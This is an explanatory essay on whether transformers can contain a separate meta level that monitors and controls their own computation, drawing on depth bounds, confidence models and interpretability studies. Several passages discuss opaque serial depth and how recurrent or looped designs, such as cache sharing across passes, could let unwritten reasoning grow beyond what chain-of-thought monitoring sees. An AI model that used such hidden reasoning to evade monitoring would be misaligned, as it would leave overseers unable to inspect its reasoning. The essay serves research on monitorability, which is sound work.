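# Whether a transformer's forward pass or its token-by-token loop can host a separate meta level

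## How a transformer computes, and what a meta level is

A transformer is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. If someone asks such a model for the capital of Australia, it may answer "Canberra" and add that it is 60 percent sure. That number may reflect what one part of the model registered while tracking how the search for an answer was going. Or a single computation could have produced both the city and the sort of percentage that usually follows such an answer, with no part of it tracking any other. Psychologists use the term "meta level" for processing that tracks other processing and can act on it. The question is whether a transformer can contain a meta level separate from the computation it tracks, and if so, where.

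*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this case by having two openly available models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, rate their own answers. One of its prompts asks for a single digit from 0 to 9, with as few tokens as possible between the finished answer and the rating. To understand what could happen in those few tokens, we need to know how the model computes.

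### Tokens, layers and the cache

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in a text occupies a position. A lookup table turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Each layer in a stack then reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so what one layer writes remains available to higher layers unless one of them cancels it. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One such run from bottom to top is a forward pass. Each forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the question is, 62 in Gemma 3 27B and 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

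Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. If the query at the end of the question matches the key at "Australia", the value at "Australia" moves to the end of the question. The causal mask excludes later positions from the comparison, so no position receives information from positions to its right.

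Later positions cannot alter an earlier one, so its keys and values stay valid for the rest of the text. The software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. This saves a great deal of computation but adds no new channel for information, because running the whole text through the model again without the cache would produce the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

To write, the software picks a token from the final probabilities, appends it to the text, runs a forward pass at the new position, and repeats. This cycle is the token loop. In the example, the loop produces "60" on a later turn than "Canberra".

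### Three routes for information, and a bound

Information can travel through a transformer by three routes. It can go up, from layer to layer in the residual stream of one position. It can go forward, when attention at a later position reads the cached keys and values of an earlier one. And it can go back to the bottom, when the top layer's output is turned into a token that enters layer 1 at the next position.

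The forward route has a restriction that is easy to miss. Write h(l, t) for the residual stream at position t after layer l, with h(0, t) for the token's starting vector. Each layer then computes

h(l, t) = F_l( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) ).

Every term on the right-hand side has the index l−1, so layer l at a later position can read the output of layer l−1 at earlier positions, but nothing that layer l or any higher layer computes there. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) shows the same pattern as a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each block receives input only from blocks below it and blocks below and to its left.

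In a chain of computation where one layer's result feeds the next, each link goes up one layer, however far it also moves to the right. The model has only L layers, so without emitted tokens no chain can be longer than L, whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer text adds more chains side by side. For example, information can rise ten layers and move ten positions to the right in 92,378 different ways, depending on how far it moves at each layer, but each of these chains is ten layers long.

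In the trivia example, suppose Gemma forms an assessment of its answer at layer 40, at the position of "Canberra". The assessment is in the residual stream that enters layer 41, so layer 41 at later positions can read it. Layers 1 to 40 have no access to it at the position where the model produces its rating, so only 22 of the 62 layers can turn the assessment into a number.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an ambiguous word. A man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. At the word "bank", the lower layers hold a blend of the two meanings, and only deeper layers resolve it to a riverbank. At every later position, the lower layers don't have access to the resolved meaning and use the word's ordinary associations instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave advice on footwear for a riverbank and then wrote that the bank very likely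 had a cash machine. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but the architecture that causes it is the same.

Inside an ordinary transformer, hidden paths run only to higher layers or later positions, so the results of high layers can return to layer 1 only through an emitted token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its analysis on this constraint. Each token allows another L layers, so a model that writes n tokens before its final one can carry out a chain of up to (n + 1) · L layers. This is why models that reason in writing before they answer can solve problems that take many dependent steps.

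The route carries little information per token, though. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 to 250,000 entries, or 17 to 18 bits, while the residual stream at a single position holds thousands of numbers. The model also may not use what it writes down. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing to think of a number for them to guess. It wrote down 42 in its reasoning, but when they guessed 42, it replied "lower".

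The bound counts layers, but each layer contains many smaller steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper limit on the longest chain between tokens is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, the limit is 11,662. That is 340 operations, or 3 percent, more than for a single token, because attention has to sum over more positions. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a similar measure to many open models and found that it closely follows the number of layers, with a few exceptions. The number of layers, L, is therefore a good enough measure for most purposes.

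Some newer designs raise the bound or escape it. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within one forward pass, so L has to count every repetition, and a 60-layer block that runs twice counts as 120 layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI built part of its Astra model this way. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Recurrent layers escape the bound by passing a state directly from each position to the next within the same layer, so a chain of computation can grow by a step with every token. Sheffield and colleagues find markedly more depth per layer in Kimi-K3, a recent open model with recurrent layers.

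MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, pointed out another way around the bound. Suppose a looped model makes ten passes per token but has cache slots for only five. Pass 6 then overwrites the slot of pass 1, and pass 1 at the next position reads a result from pass 6. Results from high layers can now reach low layers without being written as tokens, so the chain of unwritten computation can grow as long as the text. OpenAI has not said how Astra's cache works, so we can't tell from Pachocki's figure whether this happens in Astra. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 have neither loops nor recurrent layers, so the bound of L layers holds for them.

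### Object level, meta level, monitoring and control

The word "metacognition" is widely but loosely applied to language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the research and found no clear definition; many papers use the word for any model that reviews and revises its output. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, give a tighter account from psychology. They divide cognitive processes into an object level, which in their case does the learning and remembering, and a meta level, which contains a model of what the object level is doing. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the model there. In control, information flows the other way and starts, continues or stops something at the object level. They compare this to a telephone handset, where monitoring is listening and control is speaking. Control by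 itself yields no information about the object level, so a system that steers itself also needs monitoring. Both occur when people try to recall a fact, since they search longer before giving up when they feel more strongly that they know it.

"Meta" describes a relation between processes, not a kind of part. A meta-level process has a model of the object level, and the object level has no model of it. The meta-level process must also be able to influence the object level, so having information about it isn't enough. Nelson and Narens give the example of two department chairmen discussing their departments. Each learns from the other and may influence the other, but the relation is the same in both directions, so neither is meta to the other. With more than two levels, a process can be meta to one process and object to another. A transformer's layers are all built from the same two parts,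 and no component is a meta level by construction. Whether a model has one depends on what some of its processing represents about the rest and what that representation then affects.

In these terms, the object level finds "Canberra", and a rating given afterwards is retrospective monitoring if it draws on the state of the search. We can't tell from the rating alone whether it does. Nelson and Narens warn that even people's stated confidence doesn't directly measure their internal confidence. Someone who finds two answers that both seem very likely may report low confidence in the one they gave, because the other might be right. Nelson and Narens treat such reports as data that a theory of the underlying processes has to explain, and the model's "60 percent" should be treated the same way. Their terms also don't specify how independent of the object level a meta level must be to count as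 separate.

### Methods for looking inside a model

Researchers trace the source of such a report by studying the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce during a forward pass. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that place, but not that the model uses it or computed it. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima fine-tuned a small looped transformer on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward, and trained probes at every depth of the loop. These probes scored perfectly, but so did probes trained on the input vectors alone, before the loop had computed anything.

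The other methods intervene in the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to find out what depends on it. If the answers stay the same but the confidence ratings stop tracking whether the answers are right, the component mattered for the ratings and not for the answers. Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might copy activations from a question that is easy for the model into a run where it rates its answer to a hard one, and see whether the rating rises. Steering adds a vector that represents a property, such as high confidence, to the activations and measures how the output shifts. A shift shows that the vector can change the output, but the model may normally produce its output in another way.

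*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used steering, patching and attention blocking. Attention blocking tests the forward route directly by stopping a later position from reading the keys and values of a chosen earlier one. If the confidence rating changes when the model can no longer read the position just after its answer, something stored at that position was affecting the rating.

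## What it would mean for the meta level to be separate

Even if something stored just after "Canberra" affects the model's rating, it could be little more than a copy of the signal that picked "Canberra". Whether it amounts to a separate meta level depends on what "separate" means. Two levels can differ in their parts, in their stage of processing, in the directions they occupy within shared units, in their function or in their content. Levels can be separate in one of these ways but not the others, so evidence for one kind of separateness doesn't establish the others.

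### Five senses of "separate"

Two levels have separate parts if different components carry them out. For example, a company could attach a small second network to Gemma that reads Gemma's activations and warns the user when an answer looks doubtful. The second network has its own weights, and the company can remove it. When Gemma rates its own answer, the two levels don't have separate parts, at least if the parts are whole layers, because the same 62 layers produce both the answer "Canberra" and the rating.

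A separate stage requires only that one job comes after the other, at a later position or a higher layer. A model that completes an answer and evaluates it at the next position has separate stages. Taking the probability of the token "Canberra" as the model's confidence involves no separate stage, since one vector at the top layer yields both the token and its probability. Many philosophers hold that introspection detects a mental state that already exists. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010), it is natural to expect a brief delay between the state and the judgment about it. But a delay is weak evidence of a meta level, because layer 41 comes after layer 40 whether or not the model is monitoring anything.

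Two signals can also share all their units and still occupy separate directions. For example, later layers might read the strength of the answer from the sum of two units and the confidence from their difference. If the units hold 5 and 1, the answer signal is 6 and the confidence signal is 4. Adding −1 to the first unit and +1 to the second gives 4 and 2, which lowers the confidence signal to 2 but leaves the answer signal at 6. Silencing either unit would disturb both signals, so neither unit belongs to one level alone. If a single number instead carried the choice in its sign and the confidence in its size, both signals would share one direction, and pushing the confidence below zero would reverse the choice.

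The two levels are separate in function if damage to either one's job can leave the other's intact. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, collect examples from brain research. After experimenters inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, monkeys judging the direction of motion opted out of more trials, but their judgments stayed as accurate as before. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can tell visual stimuli apart well above chance but are poor at judging which trials they got right. The reverse occurs in "blind insight", where people perform at or near chance but their confidence still distinguishes their correct responses from their errors. A token's probability isn't an independent measure of confidence in this sense, because damage that scrambles the probabilities also scrambles the answer. A monitor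 has survived damage to the object level if its low ratings still pick out the wrong answers, even if its ratings fall overall, as they should when the answers get worse.

Separate content is the hardest sense to pin down. A state has it if it is about another state and doesn't merely covary with it. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes because its two metals expand at different rates. Its bend covaries with temperature, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless a system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Human ratings can covary with a person's internal states in the same way. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, people's ratings of their control over an event depended on how noisy their perception was. People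 may estimate their own noise and take it into account, which would give the rating process separate content. Or noise may change the perceptual signal that feeds the rating. The study concludes that the ratings did not recruit metacognitive processing, which favors the second explanation.

### Separateness comes in degrees

A meta level can't be completely separate from its object level, because monitoring and control both require a connection between them. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) described a form of partial separation. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly and the subsystems interact weakly, but not negligibly, with each other.

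His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. The rate r(i, j) is how fast heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside them is smaller than a small number ε. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building changes.

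In a nearly decomposable transformer, the processes that find an answer would interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the processes that evaluate it. The counterpart of the thermometer would be a summary, such as a single value for how well the search is going, that the evaluation could use without access to every detail. How separate the two are depends on ε and on how many steps they have to mix, so processes that are nearly separate across a few layers can be thoroughly mixed by the end of a forward pass. If each layer leaked 1 percent of one signal into the other, 5 percent would have leaked after 5 layers and 46 percent after Gemma's 62.

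The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption of near-decomposability a little optimistic. He pointed out that connections cutting across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so it's hard to predict their effects in general. The token loop supports his point, because when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny influence can decide which one becomes part of the text, and every later forward pass then reads that token. The coupling between two processes can therefore be weak on average and still, in a few cases, change everything that follows.

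### Confidence from one signal or from two

Fleming and Daw's models make it possible to calculate what a system gains from a partly separate evaluation. Imagine a person who has to say whether some dots are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = +1). The person's brain forms a noisy signal, X_act, with mean d. The choice, a, is +1 if X_act is above zero and −1 otherwise. Confidence, z, is the probability that the choice is correct, given the information available to the process that computes the confidence:

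z = P(a = d | available information).

In the first-order model, the same X_act determines the choice and the confidence. If the noise has variance 1 and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = +1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·X_act)).

A signal of 0.5 leads to the choice +1 and a signal of −0.5 to the choice −1, both with a confidence of 0.73. Confidence is lowest at a signal of zero, where it is one half. It can't go lower, because any evidence that made −1 more likely than +1 would also have made −1 the choice, so the system can be unsure of a choice it has just made but can never rate it as more likely wrong than right.

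The second-order model adds another signal, X_conf, also with mean d. The two signals have variances σ_act² and σ_conf² and a correlation ρ. The confidence process doesn't see X_act. It sees X_conf and the choice, and it uses what it knows about the variances and the correlation to infer what X_act might have been:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) · P(a | X_conf, d),

where P(a | X_conf, d) = ∫ P(a | X_act) · P(X_act | X_conf, d) dX_act.

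Let both variances be 1 and the correlation zero. Suppose the system chooses +1 and X_conf is −1. X_conf alone favors −1 by e² to 1, or 7.39 to 1. The system chooses +1 in 84.1 percent of cases when the truth is +1 and in 15.9 percent when it is −1, so the choice itself favors +1 by 5.30 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 5.30 to 7.39 for +1, or a probability of 0.42. Because this is below one half, the system detects a probable error. With these settings, it detects about 57 percent of its errors and wrongly flags about 3 percent of its correct choices.

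As the two signals become more correlated, they tend to be wrong together. A correlation of 0.6 cuts the share of errors that the system detects to about 30 percent, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to about 13 percent, even though neither signal is noisier. The choice also adds less to the information in X_conf, so the same disagreement gives a confidence of 0.34 at a correlation of 0.6, but such disagreements are rarer. At a correlation of 1 with equal noise, the signals are identical and the model becomes the first-order one.

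A noisy copy of X_act doesn't help either. If X_conf is just X_act plus random noise, then every value of X_act that could have led to the choice favors that choice, and so does any average over those values. The confidence of a rational process that reads only the deciding signal, however badly, therefore never falls below one half. To detect an error, the process needs evidence that the choice didn't use. Separate parts or stages don't guarantee error detection by themselves, because a component that only reads out the answer signal can be a separate part running at a separate stage and still miss every error.

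The extra evidence can arrive after the choice. Fleming and Daw describe a postdecisional model in which the confidence signal, X_conf, is X_act plus a new sample of evidence. If X_act is 0.5 and the new sample is −1.5, the system has chosen +1, but its confidence in that choice drops to 0.12. The system therefore detects errors with a single stream of evidence. Knowing the choice adds no information, because X_conf already contains everything in X_act. In the second-order model, however, knowing the choice can greatly affect confidence. When the signals are uncorrelated and X_conf is zero, which favors neither direction, confidence is still 0.84 because that is how often the system's choices are right.

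The second-order model therefore predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after they have acted than before. Fleming and Daw found this in published data on anagrams, in which people's confidence distinguished right from wrong decisions better when they reported it after deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found the same improvement in two experiments that varied whether information about a person's own response was available. These results favor a second-order model of human confidence, but the model doesn't specify where in the brain the two signals are, so X_conf could come from a parallel pathway or from the same neurons at a later moment.

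*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, with the probability of the answer's tokens as X_act and a later evaluation as X_conf. A language model has many more than two options, so the floor of one half is replaced by a limit on ranking. If the software always picks the most probable token, a first-order signal can never rank another token above the chosen one, even if the chosen token's probability is only 20 percent.

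The calculation of 0.42 describes a process that infers the decider's state. A lookup table could produce the same number from the choice and X_conf without representing a decider. So a system that detects an error must have evidence beyond the deciding signal, but it may not have any states that are about its own processing.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. People often mistake Sydney for the capital of Australia, so someone who saw only the question could guess that a model might be unsure of its answer. If the model's 60 percent confidence follows the same cue, it involves no privileged access.

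Their other condition is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from states that represent something about the states doing the task. Privileged access doesn't guarantee this. A transformer uses internal states for everything it does, and nobody thinks a model that classifies a review's sentiment is introspecting on its sentiment representations. A model could also predict a property of its own answer by computing the answer internally and reading off the property. An outsider with the same prompt couldn't do this, but the prediction would still come from an ordinary computation and not from a representation of one.

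An ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding 1 to a stored number. A reflective program can also obtain a description of a value, such as its name and type, and act on that description. A transformer always uses its internal states. Singh and colleagues ask whether it also represents those states, as a reflective program does with its values.

Accurate reports can't settle whether a model has a separate meta level. Suppose the norm, or length, of a model's activation vector is normally about 100, and an experimenter's intervention raises it to 130. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds 115 would detect every such intervention. It would also have privileged access, since the norm isn't in the prompt. But the rule responds only to the norm and has no representation of an alteration, so it would print the same sentence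 if an odd input raised the norm, and it would miss an intervention that left the norm at 100.

Singh and colleagues list several properties that would be stronger evidence of separate content, though still not proof. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer or change course. Its content should also be distinguishable from its usual cue, a high norm, which can be tested with cases that have a high norm but no intervention and cases that have an intervention but a normal norm. They say they have no direct test for second-order computation, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They treat the ability to disrupt self-monitoring separately from the task as a sign of such representation,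 not as part of its definition. On their reading, experiments on language models have not yet shown that any model meets the second condition.

Whether a monitor meets this condition depends mostly on how its signal is used later. The mechanism alone would seem to rule out every monitor, including one in a human brain, because any monitor looks like a chain of causes and effects when described in enough detail, and every link could pass for a threshold rule. The rule in the example affects only one sentence, so "high norm" explains everything it does. If the same signal also led the model to recheck its work, lower its confidence and discard a doubtful intermediate result, describing it as a sign of trouble would explain why those effects go together. Separate content is therefore closely tied to control in Nelson and Narens's sense, and like near-decomposability, it comes in degrees.

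### Self-knowledge without a monitor

Philosophers disagree about whether even human self-knowledge needs a dedicated monitor. David Armstrong and William Lycan compare introspection to perception and describe an inner sense that scans other mental states. David Rosenthal compares it to thought and describes a higher-order belief about a first-order state. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a special monitoring mechanism. Singh and colleagues aim their second condition at this family of views. Two rival accounts explain self-knowledge without an inner scanner, at least for beliefs.

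Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people learn their own attitudes through the same abilities they use to read other people's minds. He makes an exception for perceptions and similar states such as mental images, which he thinks people can introspect. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, replies that Carruthers's own architecture doesn't need that exception. Carruthers also sees no evidence that self-knowledge and mindreading can be impaired separately, a conclusion that Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, calls premature. A language model that worked the way Carruthers thinks people do would use the answer "Canberra" as evidence about whoever wrote it, and would rate its own answer much as it rates a stranger's.

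Alex Byrne's account starts from how little people find when they look inward. Someone who tries to inspect their experience of a blue mug finds only the mug and its blueness, he notes in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He proposes that people learn what they believe by looking outward and following the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p", as worded in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*. To find out whether you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, you consider whether it is the capital. The rule is reliable without a monitor because nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise, as Barnett explains in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* (2014). Barnett objects that reliability isn't enough to justify the conclusion.

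Another objection matters more for language models. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, points out that considering whether p may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. If a model arrives at "60 percent" by considering afresh how likely Canberra is to be the capital, the number describes the new computation. It could be well calibrated yet unrelated to how the original search went.

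Byrne's rule produces a belief about another belief without anything having monitored that other belief. The content condition therefore has to apply to the processing behind a report, not to the report's subject, because "I was unsure of my answer" is about the model's own processing whatever produced the sentence. Carruthers's account comes closer to a meta level, because self-interpretation uses a model of the mind that gave the answer, even though its evidence is outward behavior. His account also fits the second-order model of confidence, which Fleming and Daw describe as equivalent to inferring how well another person has performed. Fleming and Daw therefore use "second-order" differently from Singh and colleagues. A system that evaluates its answers with a partly independent signal can be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense even if it has no inner sense of its own states.

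### One network with two jobs

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so any evaluation of a finished answer comes from the network that produced it. The meta level can still be separate under Nelson and Narens's definition, which requires a relation between processes, not separate parts, because two runs of one network are two processes. Fleming and Daw likewise allow the separation between decision and confidence to be in time alone. People who proofread their own letters use the same eyes and much of the same brain that they used to write them, and still find mistakes.

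If the software gives the model the same question again and picks the most probable token each time, the second run repeats the first, errors included, so a second run isn't automatically a meta level. The two signals then have a correlation of 1. An evaluation can be partly independent only if something differs between the runs, and in a transformer that has to be the text, since the weights stay the same. Once "Canberra" is in the text, the model can compute how well that answer fits the question, which is a different task from finding an answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. People often recognize that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one.

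The later run also has to model the earlier one, and not the reverse. The causal mask makes information flow one way, but it doesn't create such a model. Most later positions use earlier results only to continue the text. One network therefore counts as two levels when the later run represents how the earlier one went, draws on evidence that didn't already determine the answer, and can change what the model does next.

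## The argument that one forward pass has no room for monitoring

When a model rates an answer that it has already written, the answer is in the text and a new forward pass can evaluate it. Within a single forward pass there is no written answer yet, and everything has to happen on one trip up the stack of layers. Some researchers think this leaves too little room for introspection, or for unwritten thought of any length. Set out in full, the argument against a monitor has four premises:

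1. A monitor needs the product of the process that it monitors.
2. Within a forward pass, information can only move up, and only through a fixed number of layers.
3. The product is finished only near the top layer.
4. A monitor must also be able to act back on the process.

If all four are true, a monitor could start only after the last layer, and it could never affect the layers that did the computation. The pass would have neither monitoring nor control, so it couldn't contain a meta level in Nelson and Narens's sense. In online debates, people often shorten this argument to the claim that transformers can't introspect because they are purely feed-forward. A network is feed-forward if no result ever returns to a component that has already run.

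Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, defend a related claim. They imagine asking a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors without revealing its choice. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and they argue that it can't have. They count hidden information as a "thought" only if it influences the output and the visible text doesn't already determine it. But the text does determine a transformer's internal state, so for anyone who has the text, the state adds no information about the output:

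I(State_t; Y_t | X_1, …, X_t) = 0.

Here X_1 to X_t are the tokens so far, Y_t is the model's output, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the state adds about the output beyond the text. Jahrens and Martinetz propose adding a random vector to the input so that the model could settle on one option in a given conversation. They point out that the network's depth would still limit any chain of unwritten thoughts, and they recommend feedback from the deep layers to the first ones to remove that limit.

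The equation doesn't rule out monitoring. The carry digit inside a pocket calculator also depends entirely on the keys pressed, and a circuit could still monitor it. Monitoring requires the monitor's state to vary with the state of the monitored process as the input changes, which can happen in a fully deterministic system. The limit on depth is a more serious objection.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

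Mozer and colleagues cite a formal version of this limit, which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023. A single forward pass that stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0. The class is defined by circuits, which are networks of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. Each gate outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, while the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length.

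A longer text gives a transformer more positions side by side but no more layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count of sequential operations still grows slightly with the length of the text, because they treat addition as combining two numbers at a time. That growth disappears with threshold gates, which take any number of inputs at once.

Although their depth is fixed, TC0 circuits can add, multiply, count and sort. Most theorists believe, without proof, that they can't compute the final order of five cups after an arbitrarily long series of swaps, because each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous ones.

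Even this limit is loose for texts of realistic length. One round can combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement and swaps 3 and 4 into another, and the next round can combine those two. This way, 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Mozer and colleagues describe the same method for finding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They also cite a later proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a number of layers proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient for a broad family of such problems with inputs of length n. As Mozer and colleagues note, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

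The theorem therefore restricts long serial computations, but judging an answer doesn't have to involve one. If the residual stream already holds the strengths of "Canberra" and "Sydney", one subtraction gives the gap between them. Measuring how widely the model's support spreads over many candidates takes a few more operations and a sum. Both calculations are well within TC0. The theorem doesn't address whether these quantities exist early enough in the pass.

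### States that move up the stack

Mozer and colleagues' own argument concerns what happens over the course of a text. They consider a state that changes with every new input,

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the input at step t. If the update really uses the previous state, an ordinary transformer has to compute the new state at a higher layer than the old one. Repeated updates push the state up until it reaches the top.

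In the example of the man with the fishing pole, the model mistook a riverbank for a bank with a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues explain this error with experiments on Gemma 2 9B by Lepori and colleagues (2025), who used a technique called Patchscopes. It inserts a vector from one run into a second prompt that leads the model to describe in words what the vector encodes. They used it to find the layer at which the meaning of "bank" settled. The model made errors when it began to form its reply before that layer, even though the chain had only two steps.

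A running estimate of how well a task is going is also a state that changes with every input. Suppose the estimate first appears at layer 20 of a 62-layer model, and each update takes one layer. After 42 updates it reaches the last layer, and the model can't update it again without writing something in its output.

But many useful estimates don't need a chain of updates. Suppose each step of a task leaves a doubt score at its own position, and the scores so far are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Attention can read them all at once and average them to 0.3 in a single layer, and could do the same with 300 scores. Mozer and colleagues describe several such shortcuts. A model can sometimes replace a long series of updates with one function of all the inputs. It can also look up earlier text instead of carrying its content forward, and update separate parts of a state independently. Depth therefore limits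 only the estimates that no shortcut can compute. An example would be a monitor that treats the same piece of evidence as harmless or alarming depending on how much earlier evidence had raised its suspicion score.

### Second steps that start too late

A model can also run out of layers while answering a single question. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave six open models incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here a model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, without writing down Lennon's name.

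They built 82,020 of these queries and removed those a model could complete by a shortcut, such as producing "Yoko Ono" even when the query left out the song. To study failures, they kept only cases in which the model got each step right separately, so the failure was in combining the two facts.

Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found the intermediate result in early layers at the end of the song's title, and the final answer in higher layers at the end of the query. In four of the six models, the intermediate result emerged later on average in failures than in successes. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it emerged around layer 12 in failures and around layer 9 in successes. In the other two models it emerged slightly earlier in failures, so lateness can't explain every error.

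Researchers suspected that layers differ in which facts they can retrieve. If the model identifies "John Lennon" only after the layers that could have retrieved his spouse, it has the knowledge but can no longer use it. To test this, they copied the vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position and let the pass continue from there, so that the intermediate result went through the layers it had missed. In up to 66 percent of failed cases, at least one such copy led to the right answer. That figure depends on choosing the best pair of layers for each query afterwards, from 496 possible pairs in a 32-layer model, so a rule fixed in advance would repair fewer cases.

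A monitor therefore needs free layers above the answer that can do the monitoring. A check that has to retrieve a fact can fail because the layers that could retrieve it are lower down, while a check that only compares quantities already in the residual stream is less likely to fail this way.

### A check that runs before the result

In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues found a different problem with timing. They gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short worked solutions to addition problems and had them judge whether each was valid. Some solutions had a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16. Others had the right sum but the wrong conclusion, such as 5 + 8 = 13 followed by "Jane has 16 apples". The researchers paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted a pair as a success only if the model judged both correctly. On average, the models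 succeeded on 59 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the type of error.

The researchers then estimated how much each connection between the models' components affected the verdict. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce it. The verdict depended in large part on certain attention heads, which are units within a layer's attention that each compare positions separately. These heads were in the lower to middle layers, and they compared the numbers in the solution with each other but not with the true sum. They could detect that 13 and 16 didn't match, but if a solution gives 16 in both places, this comparison detects no error.

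The same models computed the sum 5 + 8 mostly in layers above the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to the residual stream lower down, the models became much better at detecting errors, which effectively closed the gap between computing and checking. So the models could use the correct sum to detect errors, but they normally computed most of it too late for the check.

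This is good evidence that the timing problem occurs in trained models, but it doesn't show that a pass has no room for a check. Comparing two numbers in the text takes little computation and catches any error that makes them differ, so training may have done little to favor a better check in later layers. A model that computed small sums earlier, or one with more layers, could compare the stated number with its own result. The solutions were also part of the prompt, so the experiment tested how models check a given text, not how they monitor their own search for an answer.

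### The depth condition

We can state how much room a monitor needs as an inequality. Let k be the layer at which the information that the monitor reads becomes available. Let m be the number of further layers it takes to assess that information, and c the number of layers it takes for the assessment to change the output. In a model with L layers, one pass can contain this monitoring and control only if

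k + m + c ≤ L.

Suppose a 60-layer model settles on "Canberra" at layer 38, spends 5 layers computing how far Canberra is ahead of Sydney, and needs 7 more to turn a narrow lead into a cautious "probably". It finishes at layer 50, with ten layers left. If it settled on "Canberra" only at layer 52, it would need 64 layers, so the pass would end before the caution could affect the output. With these values of m and c, the model must settle by layer 48.

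As with any unwritten chain, the count resets only when the model emits a token. But the m and c layers can still work on the task. Each has many attention heads and thousands of units, so it can assess an earlier result and continue the task at the same time.

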